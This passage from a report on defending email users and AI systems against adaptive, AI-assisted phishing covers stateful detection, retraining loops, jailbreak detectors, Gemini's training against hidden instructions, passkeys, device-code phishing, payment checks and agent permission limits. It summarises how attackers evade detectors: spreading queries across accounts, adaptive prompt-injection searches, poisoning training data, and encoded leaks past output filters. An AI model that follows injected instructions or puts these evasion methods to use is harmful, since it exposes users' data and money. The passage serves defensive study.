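Researchers tested these systems mainly on images, where similarity is easier to define than in text. *Blacklight* originally left text to future work, but Feng and colleagues report that its developers also claim perfect detection of an attack that swaps synonyms in film reviews. That test is very different from one on email, but mail providers can use the same principle.

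A provider can compare the wording, senders, links and payment details of messages across all its accounts. For example, twenty versions of an invoice email might arrive at the same three newly opened mailboxes in an afternoon, each with a slightly lower spam score than the last. A provider that noticed this series could block the links and sending accounts, limit further tests, or retrain its filter on those messages.

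Similarity alone would be a poor reason to block messages, because an online shop also sends thousands of nearly identical receipts, much like the camera footage in the test by Lee and colleagues. The order of events distinguishes the attacker from the shop, but not from an honest marketer who keeps rewriting a newsletter until it stops landing in the spam folder. To tell those two apart, the provider needs other evidence, such as a sender falsely claiming to be a bank. Comparing messages across accounts also requires the provider to keep information about private mail, though using fingerprints that are hard to reverse reduces the risk.

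Fingerprints work well when an attacker makes small edits. A 100-word email contains 96 overlapping five-word sequences, and changing one word alters at most five of them, so at least 91 still match. A language model can rewrite the whole email and leave few or no matches, and no two messages in the EvilTokens wave were identical. A provider can compare meanings instead of exact words, but this causes more false alarms because many honest companies also ask customers to pay an invoice by Friday. Details that are harder to change, such as the bank account that receives the money, can link messages better than their wording.

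Attackers can also weaken detection by using many accounts. Chen's system can't flag an account until it has at least 50 earlier queries to compare. An attacker who needed 9,000 queries could therefore avoid detection by spreading them over 180 accounts, unless the provider compared accounts with one another. If each account cost $2, the search would cost $360. The attacker would have to send 2,000 emails to recover that, at the earlier example's profit of 18 cents per email. Phone checks and other obstacles to opening accounts raise the number of emails needed, but they also exclude some honest people, such as those without their own phone.

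A company that hosts an AI model can apply account-level detection earlier, when the attacker writes the message. It may see repeated requests to revise the same text. It may also see the results of earlier messages, because an attacker who wants the model to learn from them has to put them in the prompt. A request that includes click rates alongside an email impersonating a bank is much stronger evidence of an attack loop than the email alone. The company can then look for other accounts that submit the same texts, share payment details or follow the same sequence of requests.

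But honest users make similar requests. Marketing agencies ask for better versions of emails that got few clicks, and companies like Hoxhunt write realistic phishing emails for training. A mistaken ban could stop their work, and checking for misuse means keeping and examining customers' conversations. An immediate ban also gives the attacker feedback. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban by a random amount, though the attacker might continue in the meantime.

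Attackers can also divide the work among several companies' chatbots. TheMailer reportedly works with six, so if an operator used them equally, each developer would see about a sixth of the requests. The developers wouldn't necessarily see which emails reached inboxes, and the mail provider wouldn't see the prompts. If the developers and the mail provider shared the links and account details they had found, they could reconstruct the search, but they would also spread information about customers who turn out to be innocent. If the attacker runs a downloaded model instead, detection depends on mail providers and recipients.

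## Defences that are updated in response

A defender can also run a loop by collecting attempts that got through, labelling them, retraining the detector or writing a new rule, testing the result for false alarms and deploying it. The attacker then faces a defence that changes. How much this helps depends on how long each round takes and which attempts the defender sees.

### The defender's loop

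One of the best-documented loops protects chatbots, not inboxes. The security company Sangfor sells a guardrail, a small model that screens what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, some of whom work for Sangfor, describe how the company updates it:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm a new kind of attack and gather at least 30 examples | about 2 hours |
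| Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless | about 5 hours |
| Software checks the examples and keeps the most useful | about 3 hours |
| The company retrains and tests the guardrail | about 6 hours |

The work takes 16 hours in total, or 24 when the guardrail needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language that the models wrote poorly.

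The 16 hours don't include the time it takes to notice an attack. In Oest and colleagues' data, the average attack lasted 21 hours and anti-phishing services detected it after about nine, so a 16-hour update that began at detection would arrive about four hours after the last victim's visit. The update could still help against the next campaign, but stopping the current one would require a faster defence, such as a blocklist.

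Defenders can't learn from attempts they never see, such as tests on a private copy of a model and emails that recipients delete without reporting. Stateful detection can recover some of these attempts.

Other attempts reach the defender but look too ordinary to attract attention. An earlier system, AdaptiveGuard, retrains when it receives unusual inputs. It never retrained in response to two kinds of misinformation that Ming and colleagues tested, because the text looked like normal traffic. Their own system also searches for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, but it alerts staff only when at least 30 form a group. A similar rule for email could miss a fraudster who wrote to only 20 people.

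### A race in numbers

Suppose an attacker is testing which of two templates is better, and their true click rates are 3% and 4%. A conventional test takes 5,300 messages per template, or 10,600 in total, so an attacker who sends 2,000 a day needs 5.3 days. Assume that clicks arrive immediately and that each update to the defence removes any advantage the attacker has found, so the next test can't build on earlier results.

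Without learning, the attacker would split 60,000 messages a month equally between the templates and get 2,100 clicks. Learning adds to that only if time remains to use the result:

| Defence updated | Time left after each test | Extra clicks per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | None | 0 |
| Every week | 1.7 days | about 73 |
| Every 30 days | 24.7 days | about 247 |

Daily updates look perfect here only because the attacker runs a conventional test before choosing a template. An attacker who instead sends 480 messages of each template and keeps the one with more clicks will pick the better template four times in five, and needs only half a day. This attacker gains about 94 clicks a month even against daily updates. A campaign as large as the fake-subscription scam could finish even the conventional test well before a daily update.

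The most important assumption is that every update removes the better template's advantage. This is plausible if the template did better because it got past the filter. If it did better because it persuaded more people, a new filter makes no difference unless it happens to block that template. If each daily update has only a 10% chance of removing the advantage, the advantage lasts through the 5.3-day test, which spans five updates, 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

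Real data also suggest that frequent updates aren't enough. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week, with its own verdicts as labels, raised the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, with false alarms held at 0.1% in both cases. Retraining on human labels did no better, and on the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

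Retraining frequency mattered when the detector started with only a week of labelled data. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. With human labels it caught 99.8% on either schedule, so accurate labels improved detection more than frequent retraining did.

These attackers weren't trying to beat the detector, though, and their methods changed slowly. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attempts from two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. A separate monitor, which checked whether a suspicious text could make a model answer other forbidden questions, caught 51% and 79%. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026)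 proposes another kind of alert, based on a statistical test of whether any known source of attacks explains a recent stretch of traffic.

### Rapid response from a few examples

Defenders can update sooner if they need fewer examples. In rapid response, a language model writes many variations on a few observed attacks, and the defender trains a detector on them. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) with six kinds of jailbreak against three language models. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind and had a model attempt 1,000 variations on each example.

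The best method retrained a detector on these variations and on harmless requests. It cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attempts of the same kind and more than 15-fold for modified versions that the detector hadn't seen. Much of the reduction came from the variations. Across both sorts of attempt, the success rate was about 12% when the researchers trained only on the original examples and 1.3% when they used all the variations.

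In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules. These also worked well against attempts of the same kind, but much less well against modified versions. A rule may be quicker to deploy than a retrained detector, but it is easier for an adaptive attacker to evade.

The retrained detector refused few additional harmless requests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because its training and test requests came from the same collection. They also assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm. In fraud, it could limit a campaign that steals small sums from thousands of people, but it would come too late for a company that loses a million dollars to the first email.

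### Training on simulated attacks

Defenders can generate attacks themselves instead of waiting for a first victim. Young and colleagues used batches of model-written emails to improve two detectors' instructions. Accuracy rose from 57% to 80% for one detector and from 70% to 79% for the other, averaged over the nine batches after the first.

With its original instructions, the second detector caught 99% of the phishing emails but flagged many legitimate ones. The new instructions reduced the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 84% of the phishing emails.

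One model wrote all the emails, so a detector could learn that model's writing style instead of the signs of real fraud. In one published example, the generator put the words "suspicious link" in the phishing email itself, which a competent criminal would avoid. The researchers didn't test the detectors on real emails, and they left feedback from the detector to the generator for future work.

A simulated attacker that keeps changing should produce more varied examples. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail continually trained on attacks from such an attacker. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe texts across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure false alarms or performance against attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

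### How Google trained Gemini against hidden instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of training a model on simulated attacks, and of what happens when attackers adapt afterwards. In the published tests, the injections were hidden instructions meant to make the model send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

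The researchers first tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0. They attacked each one with texts that three search programs had developed against the undefended model, then ran the programs again with the defence in place so that they could search for texts it missed. The second, adaptive attack did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and program.

In the other eight combinations, the fixed attack did better. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness. A defender who ran only the adaptive test could then wrongly conclude that the model was secure, so the researchers recommend running both tests.

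For Gemini 2.5, they added simulated attacks to the model's training. They generated conversations that involved many tools and kinds of private data, and used the search programs to produce thousands of varied attacks. They paired the attacks with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden instructions. The training included attacks through email but none through calendar events, so the calendar tests show how far the lessons carried over. All the attacks in the table are adaptive, and each cell gives the success rate against Gemini 2.0 and then Gemini 2.5:

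| How the search program worked | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Explored several lines of rewriting and kept the most promising | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Rewrote the text with advice from a second model | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Added random fragments of text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, and the researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability. The gains were smallest against readable text, which is what a phishing email needs. The two versions of Gemini also differed in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole change. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have made it easier to attack with ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow malicious ones better.

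Testing only on old attacks would have been misleading. The success rate of 1,799 examples developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%, yet one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced that to 6.2%. With the same warning, the attack had succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, so the combination worked better than either defence alone.

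The warning may be impractical for users who want Gemini to share their information with someone they trust. The researchers also used the same three search programs for training and testing, and say protection against unknown kinds of attack can't be quantified. The tests covered only the model, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

### When attacker and defender both learn

Only the attackers could adapt during a test in Google's work, not the model. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) lets both sides learn in a contest over image classifiers. The attacker looks for a small change to a picture that will make the classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For each query, the defender returns either the classifier's real answer or, to mislead the attacker, its second choice.

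The researchers call this contest an Adversarial Markov Game. The two sides take turns, and neither sees everything. The attacker sees only the labels that come back, and the defender sees pictures without knowing who sent them. Harmless users' pictures arrive at random among the attacker's. In the simplest version, let $\alpha_t$ be 1 if the defender treats the attacker's query $t$ as hostile and 0 otherwise. Over $T$ queries, the two scores are

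$$\text{defender: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \qquad \text{attacker: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\alpha_t)$$

The scores always add up to $T$, so one side can gain only at the other's expense. In the experiments, the attacker's score also depended on how small a change it found, and the defender lost points for misleading harmless users.

If one side stops changing, the other can treat it as part of a fixed environment and learn the best response by trial and error. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded within 5,000 queries on small colour photographs:

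| Attacker | Defender | Attack that traces the classifier's boundary | Attack that searches at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 100% | 5% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 7% | 0% |
| Learns | Fixed | 85% | 93% |
| Fixed | Learns | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Trained earlier, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Learns | Learns at the same time | 1–23% | 0–5% |

The fixed defence seemed strong until the attacker began to learn. When both learned, the defender recovered most of what it had lost, and the classifier's accuracy on harmless pictures fell by less than half a percentage point. The ranges in the last row run from the best result for the defender to the best for the attacker. Training both sides at the same time wasn't always better than freezing a well-trained defence, and no theory guarantees that two learners will settle on good strategies.

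In a mail filter, deliberately wrong verdicts would carry the same risk as random ones. Half of the queries in the experiment came from the attacker, but one attacker's tests would make up a far smaller share of a large provider's mail. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also allowed only one attack at a time.

### Objections to constant updating

Critics can argue that each update prepares the defence for past attacks rather than new ones. The Gemini results support this criticism, since training worked much better on old attacks than on one of the new ones. Using varied training examples and keeping old ones both reduce the problem. Sangfor retrains its guardrail from the original base model each time, using selected examples from every earlier round. After six rounds, the guardrail still did well on the first threat.

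An attacker can also poison the loop by supplying misleading examples. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that corrupting 1% of the training data for rapid response could make the detector flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. Screening submitted attacks before using them caught about 90% of the corrupted ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the rest, but they expect a more adaptive attacker to evade it more often. They argue that a defence can't fully combine fast updates, broad generalisation and resistance to tampering. Sangfor gives up some speed by having staff confirm each new threat, partly to make poisoning harder.

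False alarms can also accumulate as rules are added. If a company adds 50 rules and each independently flags 0.1% of legitimate mail, together they flag about 4.9%. Retraining can avoid this if the examples include harmless messages that resemble the attack. Sangfor's original guardrail blocked 67% of harmless requests in a test of role-play, a common disguise for jailbreaks. After the company trained it on both harmful and harmless role-play, the rate fell below 2%.

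Defenders also have to keep updating the detector indefinitely. A security company can afford two hours of staff time per threat, but the training data grow with every round. Using less of the new data can save money but weaken the detector. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data it was least certain about, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, with false alarms held at 1%.

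### Pooling data from many campaigns

A defender who protects many organisations can spread these costs across them, and can learn from more attempts than any one attacker makes. Suppose a company's staff report one example of a new scam each day. The company would need a month to collect the 30 examples that Sangfor's process requires. A mail provider that served 100 such companies would collect them in about seven hours.

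Attackers working separately don't get this benefit. If each of 100 fraudsters sends 100 messages a day, each needs 106 days to compare the 3% and 4% templates. A provider that handles all their mail sees 10,000 messages a day. It may not know which messages persuaded people, but it can learn to recognise the features the messages share.

One customer's experience with a guardrail can protect other customers. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that noticed the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling. Defenders can also use public sources. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to its knowledge without human help, though it can find only published attacks.

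When defenders pool reports, a poisoned report could affect every customer at once, and sharing examples may expose private mail. Criminals can pool results too, for instance if the seller of a phishing kit collects them from every buyer. The defender's advantage is smallest against an email written for a single victim, because there may be no similar messages to compare it with.

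## Defences that do not depend on recognising the message

Defences that make the harmful action harder to complete don't have to tell a fraudulent message from an honest one, and they reduce what an attacker gains from better persuasion. Suppose an attack loop doubles the share of recipients it persuades, from 3% to 6%. If everyone who is persuaded can complete the action, the attacker gains 30 more victims per 1,000 delivered messages. If only one in a hundred of them can, the gain is 0.3 victims, and if nobody can, the gain is zero.

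Each of them gives a narrow guarantee and rests on an assumption:

| Measure | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, a login that works only at the real site's address | A false site gets nothing it can use to log in | The account has no weaker way in |
| Block on device-code sign-in | Nobody can let in an attacker's device by entering a code | Few accounts are exempt |
| Payment delay | The money stays put for a set time | Someone notices the fraud in that time |
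| Confirmation through a known number | The message can't vouch for itself | The number on file is right, and staff call it |
| Two-person approval | One deceived person can't pay alone | The second person checks independently |
| Permission limits for an AI agent | A manipulated agent can't exceed its limits | Software outside the model enforces them |

### How a passkey login works

People can type a password into a false login page. Adding a one-time code doesn't solve this, because the false page can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site before it expires. NIST doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant, since nothing ties the code to the session the person meant it for. Its guidelines define phishing resistance as keeping login secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", so it makes no difference how the person reached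 the false site.

A passkey is a pair of mathematically linked keys. The site keeps the public key, and the person's device or password manager keeps the private one.

1. When someone sets up a passkey, the device creates a new pair of keys and stores the private key with the site's domain name, such as bank.example. The site receives only the public key.
2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a random number that it will accept only once.
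3. The browser hands over the challenge together with the domain name of the site it is really connected to.
4. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that domain. If it finds one, the person confirms with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature.

In simplified form, the response is

$$S = \mathrm{Sign}_k(\text{challenge}, \text{domain})$$

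where $k$ is the private key. The site accepts $S$ only if the signature matches its public key, the challenge is the one it has just sent, and the domain is its own.

If an email persuades a customer to log in at bank-login.example, the browser reports that address and the device finds no passkey for it, so it signs nothing. The attacker can fetch a fresh challenge from the real bank and pass it on, but the browser still reports the fake address. A response recorded during an earlier login is useless too, because it contains an old challenge. The customer also has no code to read out or type, so even complete trust in the email doesn't help the attacker.

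The guarantee depends on the browser identifying the site correctly, which it does by checking the certificate for the site's domain name. An attacker who obtained a false certificate for the bank and could redirect the customer's traffic might get past this check. For that reason, NIST considers a method called channel binding more secure. It ties the login to one encrypted connection, and some US government identity cards use it. Neither method protects someone whose device is already running malicious software.

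The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in 2026 that it would begin recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* describes every traditional second check added to a password as phishable, including text messages, app codes and approval prompts. It rates passkeys as at least as secure as these methods against every common attack on login credentials.

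Authsignal, a company that sells login software, quotes figures from the agency's technical paper on how common those attacks are. Guessing passwords and trying stolen ones account for 97% of them, and almost any second factor stops both. Relaying a login through a false site accounts for 0.24%, so moving from codes to passkeys stops few additional attacks. Relayed logins probably account for much more than 0.24% of actual losses, though, because they often succeed, while password guesses take almost no effort and usually fail.

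### What passkeys leave open

An account that accepts either a passkey or a password with a texted code is only as secure as the password and code. The false site can steer the customer towards the weaker option, which security researchers call a downgrade attack. Proofpoint's *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* describes a way to do this, though the company hadn't seen criminals use it and still recommends passkeys. The NCSC expects such attacks to increase as passkeys spread, according to Authsignal's quotation from its paper. Removing the weaker login prevents this attack but makes it harder to help someone who has lost every device that holds their passkey.

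Device-code phishing can let an attacker in even when the passkey works as designed. Many televisions and printers have no convenient way to enter a password, so they show a short code that the owner enters on a Microsoft page on a phone or computer. Once the owner signs in, Microsoft gives the device access to the account.

In the fraudulent version, the attacker requests the code and persuades the victim to enter it. The page belongs to Microsoft, so the browser shows the right address and the passkey signs the challenge. The login proves that the victim is present at the real site, but not that the device asking for access is the victim's. A victim who is already signed in may only have to confirm the request. The codes expire after 15 minutes, but Microsoft found that attackers had used automation to get around that limit.

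Markovic (2026), in *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations*, reports Huntress's findings on one such campaign. In November 2026, attackers used 326 users' accounts to register 468 of their own devices in the 305 organisations' Microsoft systems. Registration gave each device a credential that kept working after the victim changed their password, so an administrator had to delete the device to end the access. Where Huntress could also see alerts from Microsoft's security software, the software had raised an incident for 25 of 47 victims, so detection after the attack missed nearly half of them.

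The campaign came soon after Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced that the company and its partners had disrupted EvilTokens, the rented service behind many earlier device-code attacks. Disrupting that one service evidently didn't stop attackers from using the technique.

### Restricting device-code sign-in

An organisation can block this kind of sign-in. Microsoft says that customers rarely use it but attackers often do, so blocking it disrupts few legitimate users. Since 2025, Microsoft has offered policies that it manages on customers' behalf, which were announced in *New Microsoft-managed policies to raise your identity security posture* (Gupta, 2025).

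Microsoft's *Block authentication flows with Conditional Access policy* advises getting as close as possible to a complete block. Administrators first search their sign-in records for legitimate uses. They then run the rule in report-only mode, which shows what it would have blocked, and switch it on once they know it won't interrupt anyone's work. Emergency accounts stay exempt so that a mistake in the rule can't lock out every administrator.

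Some meeting-room equipment needs device codes during installation and sometimes afterwards. Microsoft recommends exempting only the accounts assigned to those rooms, with a named owner for each exemption and regular reviews. An exemption can't be limited to one application, so an exempt employee could still approve an attacker's request for email or files.

The same instructions also exempt the service that registers new devices. That exemption deserves particular scrutiny because the November attackers kept their access by registering devices. Microsoft's simpler policy, for organisations with no established use of device codes, doesn't include the exemption.

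### Checks on payments

A fraudster may not need a login to get an invoice paid, because a deceived accounts clerk can sign in correctly and send the money to the wrong account. Checks on the payment itself can still stop the loss, provided that nothing in the message can satisfy them.

The simplest defence is to confirm the request through a separately known phone number. When an email gives new bank details for a supplier, the clerk calls the number already on file to check the change. For business email fraud, the FBI similarly advises confirming any change of account number or payment procedure with the person who supposedly requested it, in person or by phone. Calling a number in the email would defeat the purpose, because the attacker would answer. Relying on an incoming call from someone claiming to be the supplier would also defeat it, however familiar the voice. The number on file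 needs protection too, because an attacker could ask the company to update it a month before sending the false invoice.

Delaying a payment gives people time to notice fraud. Since 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Even a short delay could help a great deal against a mass campaign. Staff often report phishing within minutes, as Rozema and Davis found, so a company that held unusual payments for a day would usually hear from a suspicious colleague before the money left. But if the fraudster wrote to only one person, nobody else may ever see the email, and the delay helps only if it prompts someone to check. Delays also make an attack loop that learns from payments wait longer for each result.

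Two-person approval changes the attacker's odds more than its name suggests, but only if the second person really checks. Suppose a message has a 3% chance of deceiving each approver:

| Second approver | Chance that the payment goes through |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Checks independently | 0.09% |
| Approves without checking four times in five | 2.4% |

If two people must approve a payment and each checks it independently, a loop that doubles the chance of deceiving each person, from 3% to 6%, raises its success rate from 0.09% to 0.36%. This fourfold increase adds only about three successes per 1,000 attempts, compared with 30 if one person could approve the payment alone. The loop also learns more slowly, because an attacker who counts payments would need about 4,800 messages per template to detect the improvement, compared with about 750 without the second approver.

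These benefits disappear if the second approver reads the same persuasive email and trusts the colleague who forwarded it. A second approval works better when the approver starts from the company's own records of the supplier and the order.

The effect of these checks would be hard to measure in a trial like those on phishing training. Researchers can send employees thousands of simulated emails, but most companies face few serious attempts at payment fraud in a year, and one large loss can dominate the total. The case for the checks therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how they work. The staff time they take is easier to estimate. A company that receives 20 changes of bank details a month and spends ten minutes confirming each one uses a little over three hours a month.

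### Limits on AI agents

For an AI agent that reads email, the equivalent of a payment check is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output.

Suppose a shop's agent can request refunds, but the payment system allows at most $50 per order and 20 refunds a day. The shop can then lose at most $1,000 a day through the agent. An attack loop that raises its success rate from 10% to 90% will reach that limit sooner but can't exceed it. Writing the same limits in the agent's prompt would not guarantee this, because an attacker could get the model to ignore them.

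Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An assistant that reads both strangers' emails and the user's private files would therefore need approval before it sent anything. These requests interrupt the user, and someone who sees fifty a day may stop reading them.

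CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), needs fewer interruptions. One model writes a short program to carry out the user's request without seeing the untrusted material. Another model reads the emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. It could, for example, refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

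On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Performance drops most on tasks where the right next step depends on what an email says, because the design restricts that kind of influence. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what it tells its user, so a malicious email could still make the agent give a false summary, which the user might then act on.

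### The Swept AI study

In their April 2026 study, Deep and colleagues at Swept AI and the University of Michigan also compared defences inside the model with a check outside it. Their adaptive attacker tried to extract three invented secrets from a chatbot's instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and defender. A defence failed when one reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1, the score for revealing all three secrets.

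| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's text for attacks | Failed at round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | Failed at round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Failed at round 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | Failed at round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | Failed at round 277 |
| Filter on the chatbot's replies | No recorded leak in 500 rounds |

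The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the instructions. It doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model, because the code checks only the reply. The company also has a much shorter list to check, since it knows its own secrets, while nobody can list every way of asking for them.

The researchers repeated the test and report no leaks in 15,000 attempts. That may be the number of attempts for each filtered set-up rather than the overall total, since they describe six runs of 5,000. If the reported result is accurate, the leak rate would be below about 0.02% for an attacker like theirs.

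But that zero partly reflects how they measured it. The scoring rule checked for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words copied from the instructions, and the filter also blocked copied text. A secret that the model reworded or encoded could pass through the filter and still score zero. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check on meaning, although it couldn't offer the same certainty.

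The attacker also used the scores to choose which attempts to develop. With the filter in place, every attempt scored zero, so the scores gave it no basis for choosing among them. An attacker with a better measure of partial success might have found an encoded leak.

Swept AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since the paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until tools like the company's own have verified the defences. This is a reason to want an independent replication, with a scorer that can recognise a secret in any form. The failures are easier to believe than the filter's perfect record, because a reply that contains all three secrets is plainly a leak. But the failures came from defences used one at a time, and combining them limited the leaks to fragments even without the filter.

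The paper's other recommendation gives a stronger guarantee than the filter. If a separate service holds the password and performs the sensitive operation, the model never sees the password and can't reveal it in any form. An attacker could still persuade the model to misuse the service, so the service needs its own limits, like the shop's cap on refunds.

### When attackers change route

A rule about an action still applies when attackers switch channels to get around it. They already use more than email. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* lists voice and video calls, text messages, QR codes and web applications. A passkey doesn't work on a false site, whether the link came by email or by text, and a two-person rule also covers a payment that someone requested by phone.

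Attackers pose a greater threat when they change what they ask the victim to do. A criminal who can't steal a usable password may ask for a device code instead. Axios reported a sharp rise in device-code phishing, which fits this pattern, but stronger logins may not have caused it, since rented kits had also made the technique available to people with little technical skill.

A defence may be worthwhile even when attackers move to another route. Suppose the blocked route used to produce 100 victims a month. If 70% of the attackers' effort moves to a route that works half as well, that route produces 35 victims, and if all of it moves, 50. The benefit disappears only if all the effort moves to an equally effective route, though the harm to each victim can also change. For example, a rogue device that survives a password reset may be worse than a stolen password.

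Attackers can also persuade someone to switch the protection off. Corbado, another company that sells login software, summarises an NCSC warning that criminals may turn to account recovery as passkeys make ordinary theft harder. If a help desk will remove a passkey for any caller who sounds convincing, an attack loop can learn to persuade the help desk. If each call independently had a 3% chance of success, 50 calls would give the attacker a 78% chance of at least one success, though each failed call would also give the help desk a chance to notice the attack.

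The remedy is to protect changes to a safeguard as strongly as the safeguard itself. Removing a passkey could require another passkey, or a day's wait with a notice to every contact address on file. A new exemption from the block on device codes could require a second administrator's approval. These rules inconvenience honest people who have lost a phone, but a company that waives them for anyone in a hurry loses the protection. Users also need to see which passkeys their account accepts. The NCSC paper predicts that more attackers will add their own passkeys after a break-in, which would let them use the safeguard to keep access.

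Such rules are hardest to apply to people spending their own money. A company can forbid its clerk to pay an unconfirmed invoice, but a bank can't indefinitely stop a customer from sending their savings to someone they believe they love. The bank can delay the payment and ask questions, but a scammer who has spent weeks gaining the customer's trust can coach them on the answers.
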